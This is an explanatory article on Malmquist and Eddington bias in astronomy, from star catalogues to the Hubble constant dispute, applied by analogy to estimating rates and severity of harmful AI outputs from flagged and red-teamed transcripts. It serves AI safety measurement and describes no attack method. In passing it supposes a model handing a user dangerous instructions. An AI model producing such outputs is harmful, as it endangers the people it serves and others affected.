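# Malmquist bias and the measurement of harmful AI behaviour from flagged and red-teamed transcripts

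## How selection by brightness or severity distorts an average and a rate

Malmquist bias is the overstatement of average luminosity in a sample that contains only objects bright enough to detect. The Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist described it in the early 1920s. A telescope detects intrinsically bright stars at distances where it misses faint ones, so bright stars make up too large a share of the stars it detects and raise their average luminosity.

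Researchers who study harmful AI behaviour face a seemingly similar problem. Harmful outputs are rare, and a random sample of conversations may contain hardly any, so they often work from transcripts that a classifier flagged, a user complained about, or a tester produced by trying to make the model misbehave. If the worst outputs are also the easiest to notice, they will be over-represented. Whether this inflates published rates of harm depends on whether "inflated" refers to the harmful share of the selected transcripts, the estimated rate of harm across all use, or the average severity of the harms found. Selection can push these in opposite directions.

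### Luminosity, flux and the flux limit

An object's luminosity is the total light it gives off. Its flux is the light reaching each unit of area at the observer's position. *The Inverse-Square Law*, a University of Hawaii laboratory handout, illustrates the difference with a 200-watt bulb that emits about 4,000 lumens. One foot away, the light has spread over a sphere with a surface of 1,810 square inches, so each square inch receives about 2.2 lumens. At two feet the sphere's surface is four times as large and each square inch receives 0.55 lumens, and at four feet each receives 0.138. The bulb's luminosity is the same at every distance. For luminosity L and distance D, the flux is L / (4πD²), which is the inverse-square law.

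A flux-limited sample includes only objects whose flux exceeds a fixed threshold. (Astronomers also say "magnitude-limited", because they express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which brighter objects have smaller numbers.) The instrument's sensitivity may set the threshold, or the survey team may choose it. The threshold determines the greatest distance at which an object of a given luminosity can enter the sample. By the inverse-square law, that distance grows with the square root of luminosity, and volume grows with the cube of distance. A star four times as luminous as another is therefore visible twice as far away, in eight times the volume of space.

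The naked eye has a flux limit too. According to *The Stars*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, a star with a hundredth of the Sun's luminosity is visible without a telescope only within 5 light-years, while a star 10,000 times as luminous as the Sun is visible out to 5,000 light-years, a volume a billion times larger. People can see roughly 6,000 stars without a telescope, and all but about 50 of them give off at least as much light as the Sun. But of the 162 stars and brown dwarfs (objects too small to shine as ordinary stars do) counted within 21 light-years of the Sun, only three are significantly more luminous than the Sun.

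### A sky with two kinds of star

To see the size of the effect, suppose that space contains only faint stars of luminosity 1 and bright stars of luminosity 100, evenly mixed, with 1,000 faint stars for every bright one. Their mean luminosity is (1,000 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 1,001, or about 1.1.

An astronomer now surveys this sky with a flux limit. The bright stars are visible 10 times as far away as the faint ones, and so in 1,000 times the volume. This exactly offsets their rarity, so the sample holds equal numbers of each kind. Its mean luminosity is 50.5, which is 46 times the true mean.

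The astronomer has measured every star in the catalogue correctly, and a better telescope would not correct the mean. Its lower threshold would increase the distance at which it can detect faint and bright stars by the same factor, so the catalogue would grow but its mean would stay at 50.5, and the astronomer would become more confident in the wrong figure.

The catalogue would also falsely show stars becoming more luminous with distance. Nearby, where even the faint stars clear the threshold, it has the true mix of 1,000 to one. Farther out, it has only bright stars. One remedy is to remove everything beyond the distance at which the faint stars disappear. This leaves a volume-limited sample with the right proportions, but it discards 999 in every 1,000 of the bright stars. Hammer, Puech and colleagues (2017), in *Studying distant galaxies*, recommend a cut of this kind for real surveys.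 In the galaxy survey they use as an illustration, low-luminosity galaxies make up most of the nearer part of the sample and are missing from the farther part. They add that the bias affects every average property of galaxies, including the rate at which they form stars.

Some conclusions from a flux-limited sample are still sound. *Evidence for a non-universal stellar initial mass function* (2007) used a magnitude-limited survey to study the mix of stellar masses in galaxies. When it repeated the analysis on volume-limited subsamples, each covering a narrow range of luminosity, the parameter of interest changed by at most 0.0116, and the trends with luminosity remained. The analysis compared galaxies of about the same luminosity, and a flux limit introduces little bias within such a group.

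### The general rule

None of this depends on light. Rinaldi (2024), in *Accounting for selection biases in population analyses*, states the rule for any population and any means of detection: the detected distribution is the true distribution multiplied by the detection probability, then rescaled so that the shares add up to one. For each type of object,

share in the sample = share in the population × detection probability ÷ α

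where α is the average detection probability over the whole population. The formula is Bayes' theorem with "the instrument detected it" as the condition. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, interpret α as the fraction of all events that a survey would detect.

The two-star sky fits the formula. Within the volume where bright stars are visible, a bright star has a detection probability of 1 and a faint star has one of 1/1,000, since only that fraction of the volume lies near enough. Multiplying each type's share by its detection probability gives (1/1,001) × 1 for the bright stars and (1,000/1,001) × (1/1,000) for the faint ones. These products are equal, so each becomes one half after rescaling.

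The sample mean differs from the true mean by the covariance between luminosity and detection probability (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) divided by α, the average detection probability. The sample mean comes out too high if more luminous objects are more likely to be detected, and too low if they are less likely. If every object has the same chance of detection, the covariance is zero and the sample mean is right on average, even for an instrument that misses 99 objects in 100. That instrument's count of objects would still be a hundred times too small, and correcting it requires knowing α.

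Applying the rule in reverse, by dividing the detected distribution by the detection probability, recovers the shape of the true distribution. Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction case by case. Rinaldi's derivation assumes that the detection probability is known perfectly, which is a strong assumption outside a worked example. The method fails where that probability is zero, because no weight can restore a type of object that never appears.

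Astronomers disagree about which selection effects to call Malmquist bias. Mandel and colleagues use the name whenever the loudest or brightest sources are most likely to be detected, and their main example is gravitational waves. *Self-similar scaling and evolution in the galaxy cluster X-ray Luminosity-Temperature relation* (2011) uses it only for the effect of brighter objects being visible at greater distances, and calls the effect of scatter carrying objects across the detection threshold "Eddington bias". *The local space density of Sb-Sdm galaxies* criticizes the use of one name for both effects and for the resulting errors in distance.

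A sample selected by a threshold can also include objects that actually fall below it. Faint objects usually outnumber bright ones, so measurement error moves more faint objects above the threshold than bright ones below it. Hammer and colleagues describe a count of infrared sources from the ISO satellite in which about a quarter almost certainly lay below the detection limit and were included because of errors in their measured flux. Systems that flag harmful transcripts have the same problem on a larger scale.

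### Flags, red teams and judges

A flagged transcript is a conversation that a classifier, a user report or a reviewer has picked out as possibly harmful. A judge then decides whether it really is harmful. The judge can be a person, but is now often another language model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million conversations, took all of its misbehaviour labels from the company's GPT-5 Thinking model.

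In red-teaming the selection happens earlier, when the tester picks an input because it seems likely to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. Without that search the transcript would not exist. Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempted goals that the judge counts as achieved. Prevalence is the share of conversations in ordinary use that are harmful. The two rates have different denominators, and converting one into the other requires information about how often ordinary users do what the testers did.

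Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, doubt that attack success rates can support many of the comparisons people draw between systems, let alone between a test and real-world use. One reason, given by Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is that an observed harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model. Changing any of those four changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur therefore requires test inputs to represent the inputs a model will receive in deployment. Most pre-release tests do not attempt this. Williams and colleagues describe the industry's usual prompts as chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial.

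Online platforms have had the same problem with user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They consider reports alone incomplete because users under-report many harms and some do not report content they sought out. Across Pinterest's policies, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

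No publication appears to have applied the term "Malmquist bias" to AI transcripts. The essay *Categorizing Selection Effects* comes closest. It groups Malmquist bias with academic journals' preference for positive results, because in both cases a threshold hides whatever gives a weak signal. The parallel with flagged and red-teamed transcripts is best treated as an analogy to be tested, and a numerical example shows what it predicts.

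### A million conversations

Suppose a model has a million conversations, of which 1,110 contain a harmful output: 1,000 mild, 100 moderate and 10 severe. A flagging system has a 5% chance of detecting each mild harm, a 40% chance for each moderate one and a 90% chance for each severe one. It also raises 401 false alarms. A judge then reviews all the flags and makes no mistakes.

| Type of conversation | Number | Chance of a flag | Flagged | Share of all harms | Share of harms found |
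|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 90.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate harm | 100 | 40% | 40 | 9.0% | 40.4% |
| Severe harm | 10 | 90% | 9 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Harmless | 998,890 | 0.04% | 401 | – | – |

The system flags 500 conversations, of which 99, or 19.8%, are harmful. The prevalence is 0.111%, so treating 19.8% as the prevalence would overstate the risk of ordinary use by a factor of 178. The 19.8% is correct as a description of the flags, and the operator can use it to see how much of the reviewers' time goes on false alarms. But it depends heavily on where the operator sets the threshold. A more sensitive setting would flag more harmless conversations and could halve the figure with no change in the model.

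Even a false-positive rate of 0.04% produces four out of five flags here, because harmless conversations are so numerous. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's labels. When one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the measured violations spurious.

An estimate of the rate of harm in all use errs in the other direction. Dividing the 99 confirmed flags by a million conversations gives 0.0099%, about 11 times too low, because the system missed 1,011 harmful conversations, 950 of them mild. On this measure, studying only flagged material understates the problem, though a critic might suspect the operator of exaggerating it. Skipping the review and dividing all 500 flags by a million gives 0.05%, which is closer to the true rate only because false alarms make up for some of the missed cases. With 1,011 false alarms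 instead of 401, the flag rate would match the prevalence exactly, even though most of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

Severe cases are 9.1% of the harms the system found but 0.9% of all harms, a tenfold exaggeration. How much this raises the average severity depends partly on the scoring scale, because severity, unlike luminosity, has no physical unit. If mild, moderate and severe harms score 1, 2 and 3, the average rises from 1.11 to 1.59. If they score 1, 10 and 100, it rises from 2.7 to 13.6. The share of severe cases is safer to compare, provided that the judges agree on what counts as severe.

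Only this last distortion, in the average severity of confirmed harms, is the strict counterpart of Malmquist bias. Malmquist's problem concerned the average of a quantity among the stars in a catalogue, where everything in the catalogue really was a star. The 19.8% comes from the same selection rule, since a harmful conversation here is about 220 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged, but it describes a mixture of harms and false alarms. The 0.0099% is a count that leaves out the harms the system missed, rather than an average over detected objects. Astronomers would call this omission incompleteness.

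Even the strict counterpart assumes that more severe harms are easier to notice. A more luminous star always has a higher flux than a dimmer one at the same distance, but a more severe harm need not be easier to detect. A user who asked for dangerous instructions and received them has no reason to complain, and a classifier may react to crude language while passing a polite conversation that does more damage. Suppose that the system caught 40% of mild and moderate harms but only 10% of severe ones. It would find 400 mild cases, 40 moderate and 1 severe, so severe cases would make up 0.2% of the harms found, a quarter of their true share. The average severity would be too low. The rate from confirmed flags, 0.044%, would also be too low, because missed cases reduce that count whatever their severity.

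The example also gives detection probabilities, which real flags do not. Reviewing flagged transcripts measures precision (the share of flags that are correct) but not sensitivity (the share of harmful cases that the system catches), because the missed cases were never flagged. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own main validation, which covered only turns its detectors had flagged. A person then checked 29 unflagged turns and found four missed cases, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. The sample is tiny, but if flags cover only a few per cent of traffic, even the lower bound would mean that the detectors had missed more cases than they found.

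Collections chosen for their harmful material have the same limitation. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) ran detectors for eight psychological risk factors on several such datasets and states that these datasets can yield neither sensitivity nor prevalence. To get closer to ordinary traffic, it added 10,066 chatbot turns from randomly sampled English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. Random sampling avoids selecting conversations for harm, but the detectors' misses and false alarms still affect the flag rates.

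## The stars for which Eddington and Malmquist derived the bias

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington calculated how far a flux limit shifts an average before Malmquist did. *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context* (Teerikorpi, 2015) traces the calculation to a 1914 book by Eddington, who wanted to know whether a newly reported division among the stars was real.

Ejnar Hertzsprung and Henry Norris Russell had proposed that stars of the same spectral type (a classification that mostly reflects surface temperature) come in two kinds, luminous "giants" and dim "dwarfs". Among red stars of type M, the two groups differed by about 11 magnitudes. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in luminosity, so a typical giant gave off roughly 25,000 times as much light as a typical dwarf.

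### Two ways of choosing stars

Astronomers needed a star's distance to work out its luminosity, and they had measured distances mostly for stars that looked bright and for stars that moved quickly across the sky and so were probably near. Nearby stars are a fair sample of the stars in space, but those chosen for looking bright are a flux-limited sample, which contains too many luminous stars. Eddington saw that M stars might appear to form two groups, even if their luminosities ran smoothly from faint to bright, because astronomers had selected them in two ways.

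To test this, he calculated how much absolute magnitudes in such a population would have to vary. He assumed that they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and found that selection by brightness shifts their mean in proportion to the square of their standard deviation. A gap of 11 magnitudes would require a standard deviation of almost 3 magnitudes. Russell had found one of 1.14, so the selection effect existed but would produce a gap of only 1.8 magnitudes, about a sixth of the gap to be explained.

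Teerikorpi reads this as Eddington concluding that selection could not explain the division between giants and dwarfs. Eddington was somewhat more guarded, because Russell's figure was an average over all spectral types and the red stars might have varied more than the rest. He also relied on the densities of double stars, which suggested that some red stars were very diffuse and others compact. Later work confirmed the division.

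### Why the mean shifts by 1.382 times the variance

Apparent magnitude, m, measures how bright a star looks. Absolute magnitude, M, is the apparent magnitude it would have at a distance of 10 parsecs, or about 33 light-years. For a star r parsecs away, the inverse-square law becomes

m − M = 5 log₁₀(r / 10)

A survey that stops at apparent magnitude m_lim can detect a star of absolute magnitude M out to a distance proportional to 10^(0.2(m_lim − M)). The searchable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance, and so to 10^(0.6(m_lim − M)). Since m_lim is the same for every star, it affects the size of the sample but not the relative numbers of bright and faint stars, which depend on the factor 10^(−0.6M). This factor increases 3.98 times with each magnitude of extra luminosity.

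If stars fill space with uniform density, the number of each kind in the sample is the number per unit of space multiplied by the searchable volume. The table shows this calculation for a Gaussian population with a spread of 1 magnitude, scaled to give 1,000 stars at the true mean. The products come from unrounded figures.

| Absolute magnitude | Relative number in space | Relative searchable volume | Relative number in the sample |
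|---|---|---|---|
| 3 brighter than the mean | 11 | 63.1 | 701 |
| 2 brighter | 135 | 15.8 | 2,145 |
| 1 brighter | 607 | 3.98 | 2,415 |
| At the mean | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 fainter | 607 | 0.25 | 152 |
| 2 fainter | 135 | 0.06 | 9 |

The sample peaks between 1 and 2 magnitudes brighter than the true mean. At still higher luminosities, the number of stars per unit volume falls faster than the volume in which they can be detected grows.

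The exact position of the peak follows from a little algebra. Since 0.6 × ln 10 = 1.382, the volume factor 10^(−0.6M) equals e^(−1.382M). A Gaussian with mean M₀ and spread σ is proportional to e^(−(M − M₀)² / 2σ²). Multiplying the two adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

−(M − M₀)² / 2σ² − 1.382M = −(M − M₀ + 1.382σ²)² / 2σ² + a constant

The right-hand side describes another Gaussian with the same spread, centred on M₀ − 1.382σ². The constant changes how many stars the survey finds but not how their magnitudes are distributed.

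For a spread of 0.4 magnitude, the shift is 1.382 × 0.16, or 0.22 magnitude, so the average star in the sample is about 1.2 times as luminous as the average star in the population. For a spread of 1 magnitude, the shift is 1.38 magnitudes, a factor of about 3.6 in luminosity. If all the stars had the same luminosity, there would be no shift.

The shape of the sample does not reveal the error, because the magnitudes still follow a Gaussian with the correct width and only the mean is shifted. As in the earlier example with two kinds of star, the depth of the survey makes no difference. *Mathematics of Statistical Parallax and the Local Distance Scale* adds that the correction applies even to a sample of one star, since any star drawn from such a survey is likely to be more luminous than the average of its type.

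### Malmquist's general formula

According to *The Classical Malmquist Bias* (1997), Malmquist came to the problem through a 1920 study of white stars of type A, which led him to ask how to recover their luminosity function from their motions across the sky. He assumed that space absorbs no light and that the stars' absolute magnitudes follow the same Gaussian distribution at every distance. *Biases of the First and Second Kind* (1997) records that he acknowledged Eddington had published the uniform-density formula first. Some astronomers therefore speak of "Eddington-Malmquist bias".

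Malmquist's advance was a formula that does not require uniform density. It uses something an observer can count: a(m), the number of stars per unit of apparent magnitude. Let μ stand for 5 log₁₀(r / 10), the distance expressed in magnitudes. A star appears at magnitude m if M and μ add up to m. The count at m is therefore a sum over all distances, in which the number of stars at each distance, n(μ), multiplies the fraction f that have the luminosity required:

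a(m) = ∫ f(m − μ) n(μ) dμ

Differentiating the Gaussian f multiplies it by −(M − M₀) / σ². Differentiating the whole equation with respect to m therefore gives

da/dm = −a(m) × (mean M at m − M₀) / σ²

and rearranging this yields Malmquist's result:

mean M at m = M₀ − σ² × d ln a(m) / dm

The last term is the slope of the natural logarithm of the star counts against apparent magnitude. A steep slope means that there are many more distant stars than near ones, so a star of a given apparent magnitude is more likely to be a luminous star far away than a faint one close by. If stars are spread uniformly through space, the counts rise by a factor of 3.98 per magnitude, the slope is 1.382, and the formula reduces to Eddington's.

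If the density of stars instead falls with distance as r^(−α), the shift becomes 0.461 × (3 − α) × σ², which is zero when α is 3. In that case, a shell of space around the observer holds as many stars as one twice as far away and twice as thick, because the outer shell has eight times the volume and an eighth of the density. A star of given apparent magnitude is then no more likely to be far and luminous than near and faint. If density fell even faster, the average would be too faint.

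The Milky Way's disk thins out above and below its central plane, so the bias varies with distance. *Distance errors and the stellar luminosity function* (2026), a set of slides on a 1989 survey paper by Stobie, Ishida and Peacock, gives the shift for a survey looking straight out of a disk whose density falls exponentially. The shift is 0.461 × (3 − y) × σ², where y is distance in scale heights (the height over which density falls by a factor of about 2.7). Close to the Sun this matches the uniform case, but at three scale heights it is zero, so the uniform-density correction would be badly wrong there. *Distances and absolute magnitudes from trigonometric parallaxes* warns against applying that correction "blindly". Unlike in uniform space, the correction in a disk also depends on the magnitude limit.

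Malmquist's general formula still applies in these cases because density enters only through the slope of the counts. In 1936 he showed that it also holds when dust absorbs light. Teerikorpi extends it to an expanding universe and calculates the shift for objects whose luminosities have a spread of 0.4 magnitude. Nearby, the shift is close to the classical 0.22 magnitude, but in one simple cosmological model it shrinks to 0.08 for objects of apparent magnitude 22, because the counts there rise less steeply. Teerikorpi is cautious about using the formula on distant galaxies and quasars, because few classes of object have the same Gaussian distribution of luminosities near and far, and measuring the slope accurately takes a great deal of data.

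### Bias at a given distance

Both formulas apply to stars grouped by how bright they look. An observer who knows the distances can group stars by distance instead, which changes the error. At any one distance, a flux limit excludes all stars fainter than a certain absolute magnitude. It excludes more of the population at greater distances, which produced the false rise in luminosity with distance in the two-star catalogue.

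For a Gaussian population, the average at a given distance is

mean M = M₀ − σ × g(t) / G(t), where t = (M_cut − M₀) / σ

Here M_cut is the faintest absolute magnitude visible at that distance, g(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and G(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t, which is the share of stars that remain visible. The formula does not include the density of stars in space, because at a fixed distance density changes how many stars there are but not which luminosities pass the cut. An inverse-cube density would therefore not remove this bias.

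Butkevich, Berdyugin and Teerikorpi (2005), in *The absolute magnitude of K0V stars from Hipparcos data*, tested an equivalent formula on orange dwarfs whose distances the Hipparcos satellite had measured. They started with 166 single stars and discarded 40 so luminous that they probably belonged to another class. Among the other 126, the more distant stars appeared more luminous, as expected under a flux limit. The formula assumes that the sample is complete up to a sharp limit, so they imposed one at apparent magnitude 9, which left 45 stars. The best-fitting curve had a true mean absolute magnitude of 5.81 and a spread of 0.33 magnitude.

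With those values, the formula gives a bias of less than a thousandth of a magnitude for stars 25 parsecs away. The bias is 0.26 magnitude at 43 parsecs, where the limit removes half the population, and about 0.8 at 60 parsecs. If the same population were spread uniformly through space and grouped by apparent magnitude, the bias would be 0.15 magnitude in every group.

Butkevich and his co-authors checked the result independently using stars within about 40 parsecs, where the limit should matter little, and again found an average of 5.81. An earlier analysis by other astronomers had given 5.69. Butkevich's group attributed the difference to double stars, which look too luminous when observers mistake a pair for a single star. Including them made the average about 0.05 to 0.1 magnitude too bright, an error about as large as a modest selection bias.

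Astronomers have never settled on names for the two effects. *Two Kinds of Malmquist Bias* (1997) tabulates the rival terms, which include "classical" and "distance-dependent", "Bayesian" and "frequentist", and Jacobus Kapteyn's "Problem II" and "Problem I" of 1914. In *Observational Selection Bias Affecting the Determination of the Extragalactic Distance Scale*, Teerikorpi (1997) proposed calling them Malmquist biases of the first and second kind. By 2015 Teerikorpi considered it "a little misleading" to use Malmquist's name for the second. The distinction matters because a correction for stars grouped by apparent magnitude is wrong for stars grouped by distance. Such confusion also complicated attempts to measure the expansion of the universe.

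### Eddington bias and errors of measurement

In 1913 Eddington described a different effect, in which measurement errors make some faint stars appear bright enough to enter a sample. *The Herschel-ATLAS Data Release 1 Paper I* (2016) uses "Eddington bias" for the resulting error in the number of sources counted at a given brightness, and "flux bias" for the tendency of the individual sources found there to be fainter, on average, than they seem.

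The algebra is the same as before, with the size of the measurement error in place of the spread in luminosity. If counts rise 3.98 times per magnitude and errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 magnitude, stars measured at a given magnitude are on average 0.12 magnitude fainter than measured, and the count at that magnitude is about 9% too high. With errors of 0.1 magnitude, the stars are only 0.014 magnitude fainter and the count is 1% too high.

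Malmquist bias arises because a flux limit selects stars that really are more luminous than average, whereas Eddington bias arises because measurement errors make stars look brighter than they are. More accurate measurements reduce only Eddington bias. *The European Large Area ISO Survey VIII* makes the same distinction, between fluctuations in measured quantities and in intrinsic ones. In that infrared survey, the Eddington bias was less than 34% for sources above one flux level and less than 13% for those above a level about 1.4 times as high, so the correction mattered most for the faintest sources.

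One survey can suffer from both biases, and the combined error can distort counts as well as averages. In *The Luminosity and Mass Functions of Low–Mass Stars in the Galactic Disk* (2010), Bochanski, Hawley and colleagues studied about 15 million dim stars, too many to measure each distance directly. They estimated each star's luminosity from its colour and calculated its distance from its apparent brightness. But stars of the same colour differ in luminosity. The survey can detect stars that are more luminous than their colour suggests at greater distances, and the method places these stars too close to the Sun. As a result, the survey overestimates the number of stars in a given volume of space.

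The constant left over from completing the square gives a rough idea of the size of this error. If stars are spread evenly through space and are equally numerous at every luminosity, a spread of 0.3 magnitude raises the apparent density by 9%, and a spread of 0.5 raises it by 27%. Bochanski and his colleagues simulated both spreads by generating artificial stars with known properties and running them through the same analysis as the real ones. They used the difference between input and output as the correction. Jeffries (2012), in *Measuring the Initial Mass Function of Low Mass Stars and Brown Dwarfs*, reports that the correction lowered the measured densities by 10% to 40%, depending on luminosity.

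The accuracy of that correction to the number of stars depended on the simulation, which needed a model of where the stars were. The size of the correction changed noticeably with the assumed spread, and Bochanski and colleagues found that their revised estimate of the thickness of the Milky Way's disk influenced the result most.

### What the formula would require of transcripts

In a transcript version, severity would replace absolute magnitude, and the chance of a flag would replace searchable volume. The sign of the bias would be reversed because brighter stars have lower magnitudes, while worse harms have higher severity scores. Suppose that severity among all harmful outputs is Gaussian with spread σ, and that the chance of a flag is proportional to e^(ks), where s is severity and k is how steeply detection improves with it. By the same algebra, the average severity of flagged harms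 is then kσ² higher than that of all harms, and the spread is the same. If each extra point of severity doubles the chance of a flag, k is 0.69, so with a spread of one point, flagged harms would be 0.69 points more severe on average.

The exponential rule can hold only while the chance of a flag stays well below 100%. If a harm of average severity has a 5% chance of a flag, doubling with each point gives 40% for a harm three points worse, and very few harms are more severe than that. But if a harm of average severity has a 40% chance, the rule gives an impossible 160% for a harm two points worse. Capping the chance at 100% then reduces the shift from 0.69 points to about 0.55.

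The number of stars a survey can detect has a similar ceiling. Once a survey can see a type of star all the way to the edge of the Milky Way, greater luminosity adds no more of them to the sample. Jeffries notes that Malmquist bias may be negligible in surveys that look beyond the edge of the population, as some very deep ones do. The bias may likewise be negligible in a flagging system that catches nearly every harm, mild or severe.

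A Gaussian also probably doesn't describe severity well. In the earlier example of a million conversations, each level of severity was ten times rarer than the one below, which is closer to an exponential decline. If severity fell tenfold per point on a continuous scale and the chance of a flag doubled per point, the average severity of flagged conversations would be 0.19 points higher than that of all conversations, while kσ² gives only 0.13. The detection rate in the example didn't rise exponentially with severity either, since it increased eightfold from mild to moderate harms but only 2.25 times from moderate to severe.

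Even if severity were Gaussian and detection exponential, an investigator would still need a value for k. Eddington could derive the equivalent number, 1.382, from the geometry of space and the assumption of uniform density. No such law connects the severity of a harmful output to its chance of being flagged, and an investigator cannot estimate k from flagged transcripts alone. A population of mostly mild harms, with a detection rate that rises steeply with severity, can produce the same distribution of flagged scores as a population of mostly severe harms with a flat detection rate. To tell these cases apart, the investigator has to examine conversations the system did not flag and estimate how often it misses harms of each severity.

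## The Hubble constant dispute and the size of the correction

From the 1970s to the 1990s, astronomers disagreed by a factor of two about how fast the universe is expanding. Both camps knew about Malmquist bias but could not agree on how large it was.

The Hubble constant, or H₀, is the rate at which the universe expands. It equals a galaxy's recession speed divided by its distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs). Astronomers can easily measure speed from the redshift of a galaxy's light, but distance is much harder to measure. If they underestimate every distance by half, their value of H₀ doubles.

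The value of H₀ also affects the estimated age of the universe. Tammann and Sandage (1983), in *The Value of Ho*, pointed out that an H₀ of 100 allows only about 10 billion years of expansion, while the oldest star clusters then seemed to be about 16 billion years old. An H₀ of 50 allows 20 billion years and avoids the conflict.

### Distances from rotation speeds

In 1977 Brent Tully and Richard Fisher showed that spiral galaxies that rotate faster are also more luminous. Rotation broadens hydrogen's 21-centimetre radio line, and the line's width does not depend on the galaxy's distance. According to Aaronson's *The Tully-Fisher Relation and Its Application to the Distance Scale* (1983), infrared luminosity rises with roughly the fourth power of rotation speed, so a galaxy that rotates twice as fast is about 16 times as luminous. Astronomers calibrate the relation on nearby galaxies of known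 distance, then use it to predict a distant galaxy's luminosity and compare the prediction with how bright the galaxy looks.

Suppose a galaxy's rotation speed predicts an absolute magnitude of −20, and its apparent magnitude is 13. The difference of 33 magnitudes puts it 40 megaparsecs away. If it recedes at 2,800 km/s, the estimated H₀ is 70 km/s per megaparsec. But galaxies with the same rotation speed vary in luminosity. If this one is half a magnitude more luminous than predicted, it is 50 megaparsecs away, and the correct H₀ is 56.

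In a complete sample, galaxies fainter than predicted would roughly balance such errors. In a flux-limited sample, these fainter galaxies drop out as distance increases, which is the bias at a given distance described earlier. The remaining galaxies are more luminous than the relation predicts, so they seem closer than they are, and H₀ appears to rise with distance. The formula for that bias gives the size of this effect for galaxies of one rotation speed.

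| Share of galaxies the flux limit removes | Excess in H₀ if luminosities scatter by 0.45 magnitude | Excess in H₀ if they scatter by 1 magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 18% | 44% |
| 84% | 37% | 102% |

Much of the dispute was about the scatter. Selection could explain a factor of two in the Hubble constant if the scatter was 1 magnitude, but if it was 0.45, the brightness limit would have to remove about 999 of every 1,000 galaxies to have the same effect.

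### The long and short distance scales

Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann defended a "long" distance scale, with H₀ near 50. Gérard de Vaucouleurs defended a "short" one, with H₀ near 100. Tammann and Sandage compared the two:

| Object | Long scale (megaparsecs) | Short scale (megaparsecs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M81 group | 3.25 | 3.1 | 1.05 |
| Centaurus group | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.11 |
| M101 group | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
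| Virgo cluster | 22 | 12.5–15 | 1.6 |
| Galaxies receding at 3,000 km/s | 60 | 30 | 2 |

The scales nearly agreed close by and diverged farther out, as they would if the short scale suffered from selection bias. Tammann and Sandage argued that beyond 4 megaparsecs the short scale depended almost entirely on de Vaucouleurs's "luminosity index", a score based on a galaxy's shape and the appearance of its spiral arms. When they tested the index on 28 bright spirals in the Virgo cluster, the galaxies' luminosities scattered by 0.64 magnitude around the predicted values. When they added 17 fainter spirals and left out a few doubtful cases, the scatter rose to 1.04 magnitudes.

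Under Eddington's formula for uniform space, a scatter of 0.64 makes distances too short on average and H₀ about 30% too high, while a scatter of 1.04 doubles H₀. The larger scatter could explain the whole disagreement, but an astronomer who had data on only the bright galaxies would not have found it.

Tammann and Sandage also simulated 500 galaxies whose luminosities had a spread of 2 magnitudes. A flux limit left 206 of them, and their average luminosity was 2.1 magnitudes too bright. Within each of the two more distant zones, the visible spread was only 1.1 magnitudes. Since the bias grows with the square of the spread, a correction based on the visible spread would have been less than a third of the necessary size.

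*Five Crucial Tests of the Extragalactic Distance Scale* (de Vaucouleurs, 1983) used the Milky Way as the standard instead of nearby galaxies and obtained an H₀ of 95 ± 10. All five tests rejected the long scale, with odds against it of at least 100,000 to one. The long scale could be right only if the Sun were about 15,000 parsecs from the centre of the Milky Way instead of 8,500. However, these odds allowed only for random errors, not for systematic ones such as a selection effect. Three of the tests also relied on the Virgo cluster, and another used the disputed luminosity index.

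He also argued that such methods largely correct themselves. A distant sample contains more luminous galaxies, but these have higher index scores or rotate faster, so the method predicts higher luminosities for them. Teerikorpi, whose 1997 review favours the long scale, replied that the compensation is incomplete. Under the formula in that review, about a fifth of the bias remains if galaxies in general have a spread of 1 magnitude and scatter by 0.5 magnitude around the relation. Most of the bias therefore cancels, as de Vaucouleurs said, but the remainder can still matter when the original bias is large.

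Marc Aaronson and his colleagues used infrared measurements and obtained values between the two extremes: 82 from the Virgo cluster, 87 from ten more distant clusters and 84 from galaxies outside clusters, after a correction for Malmquist bias. Aaronson measured a scatter of about 0.45 magnitude and calculated that the bias could be at most 0.28 magnitude, or 14% in H₀. He also cited his group's two analyses of local galaxy motions, which agreed even though only one was exposed to Malmquist bias.

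Aaronson also mistakenly believed that clusters avoided the problem because all their galaxies are at about the same distance. A flux limit still removes faint members, especially from distant clusters. *Hubble law* (2018) calls this "cluster incompleteness bias". But Aaronson had found a larger uncertainty in the nearby galaxies used for calibration. The Virgo data gave an H₀ of 76 with Sandage and Tammann's distances to those galaxies, and 103 with de Vaucouleurs's.

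### Did the expansion rate really rise with distance?

Some astronomers accepted that the bias existed but thought it too small to explain the data. *Distance Moduli from the Tully-Fisher Relation* (Giraud, 1987) used a sample of 254 galaxies and found an H₀ of 75 nearby, 90 at the distance of Virgo and 100 to 110 farther away. This rise was 2.5 to 3 times what Giraud calculated Malmquist bias would produce. Giraud took the values for the calculation from the nearer part of the sample, where the flux limit should matter least, but the result was sensitive to those values. Because the bias grows roughly with the square of the scatter, it would have explained the whole rise if the true scatter were 1.6 to 1.7 times the assumed one.

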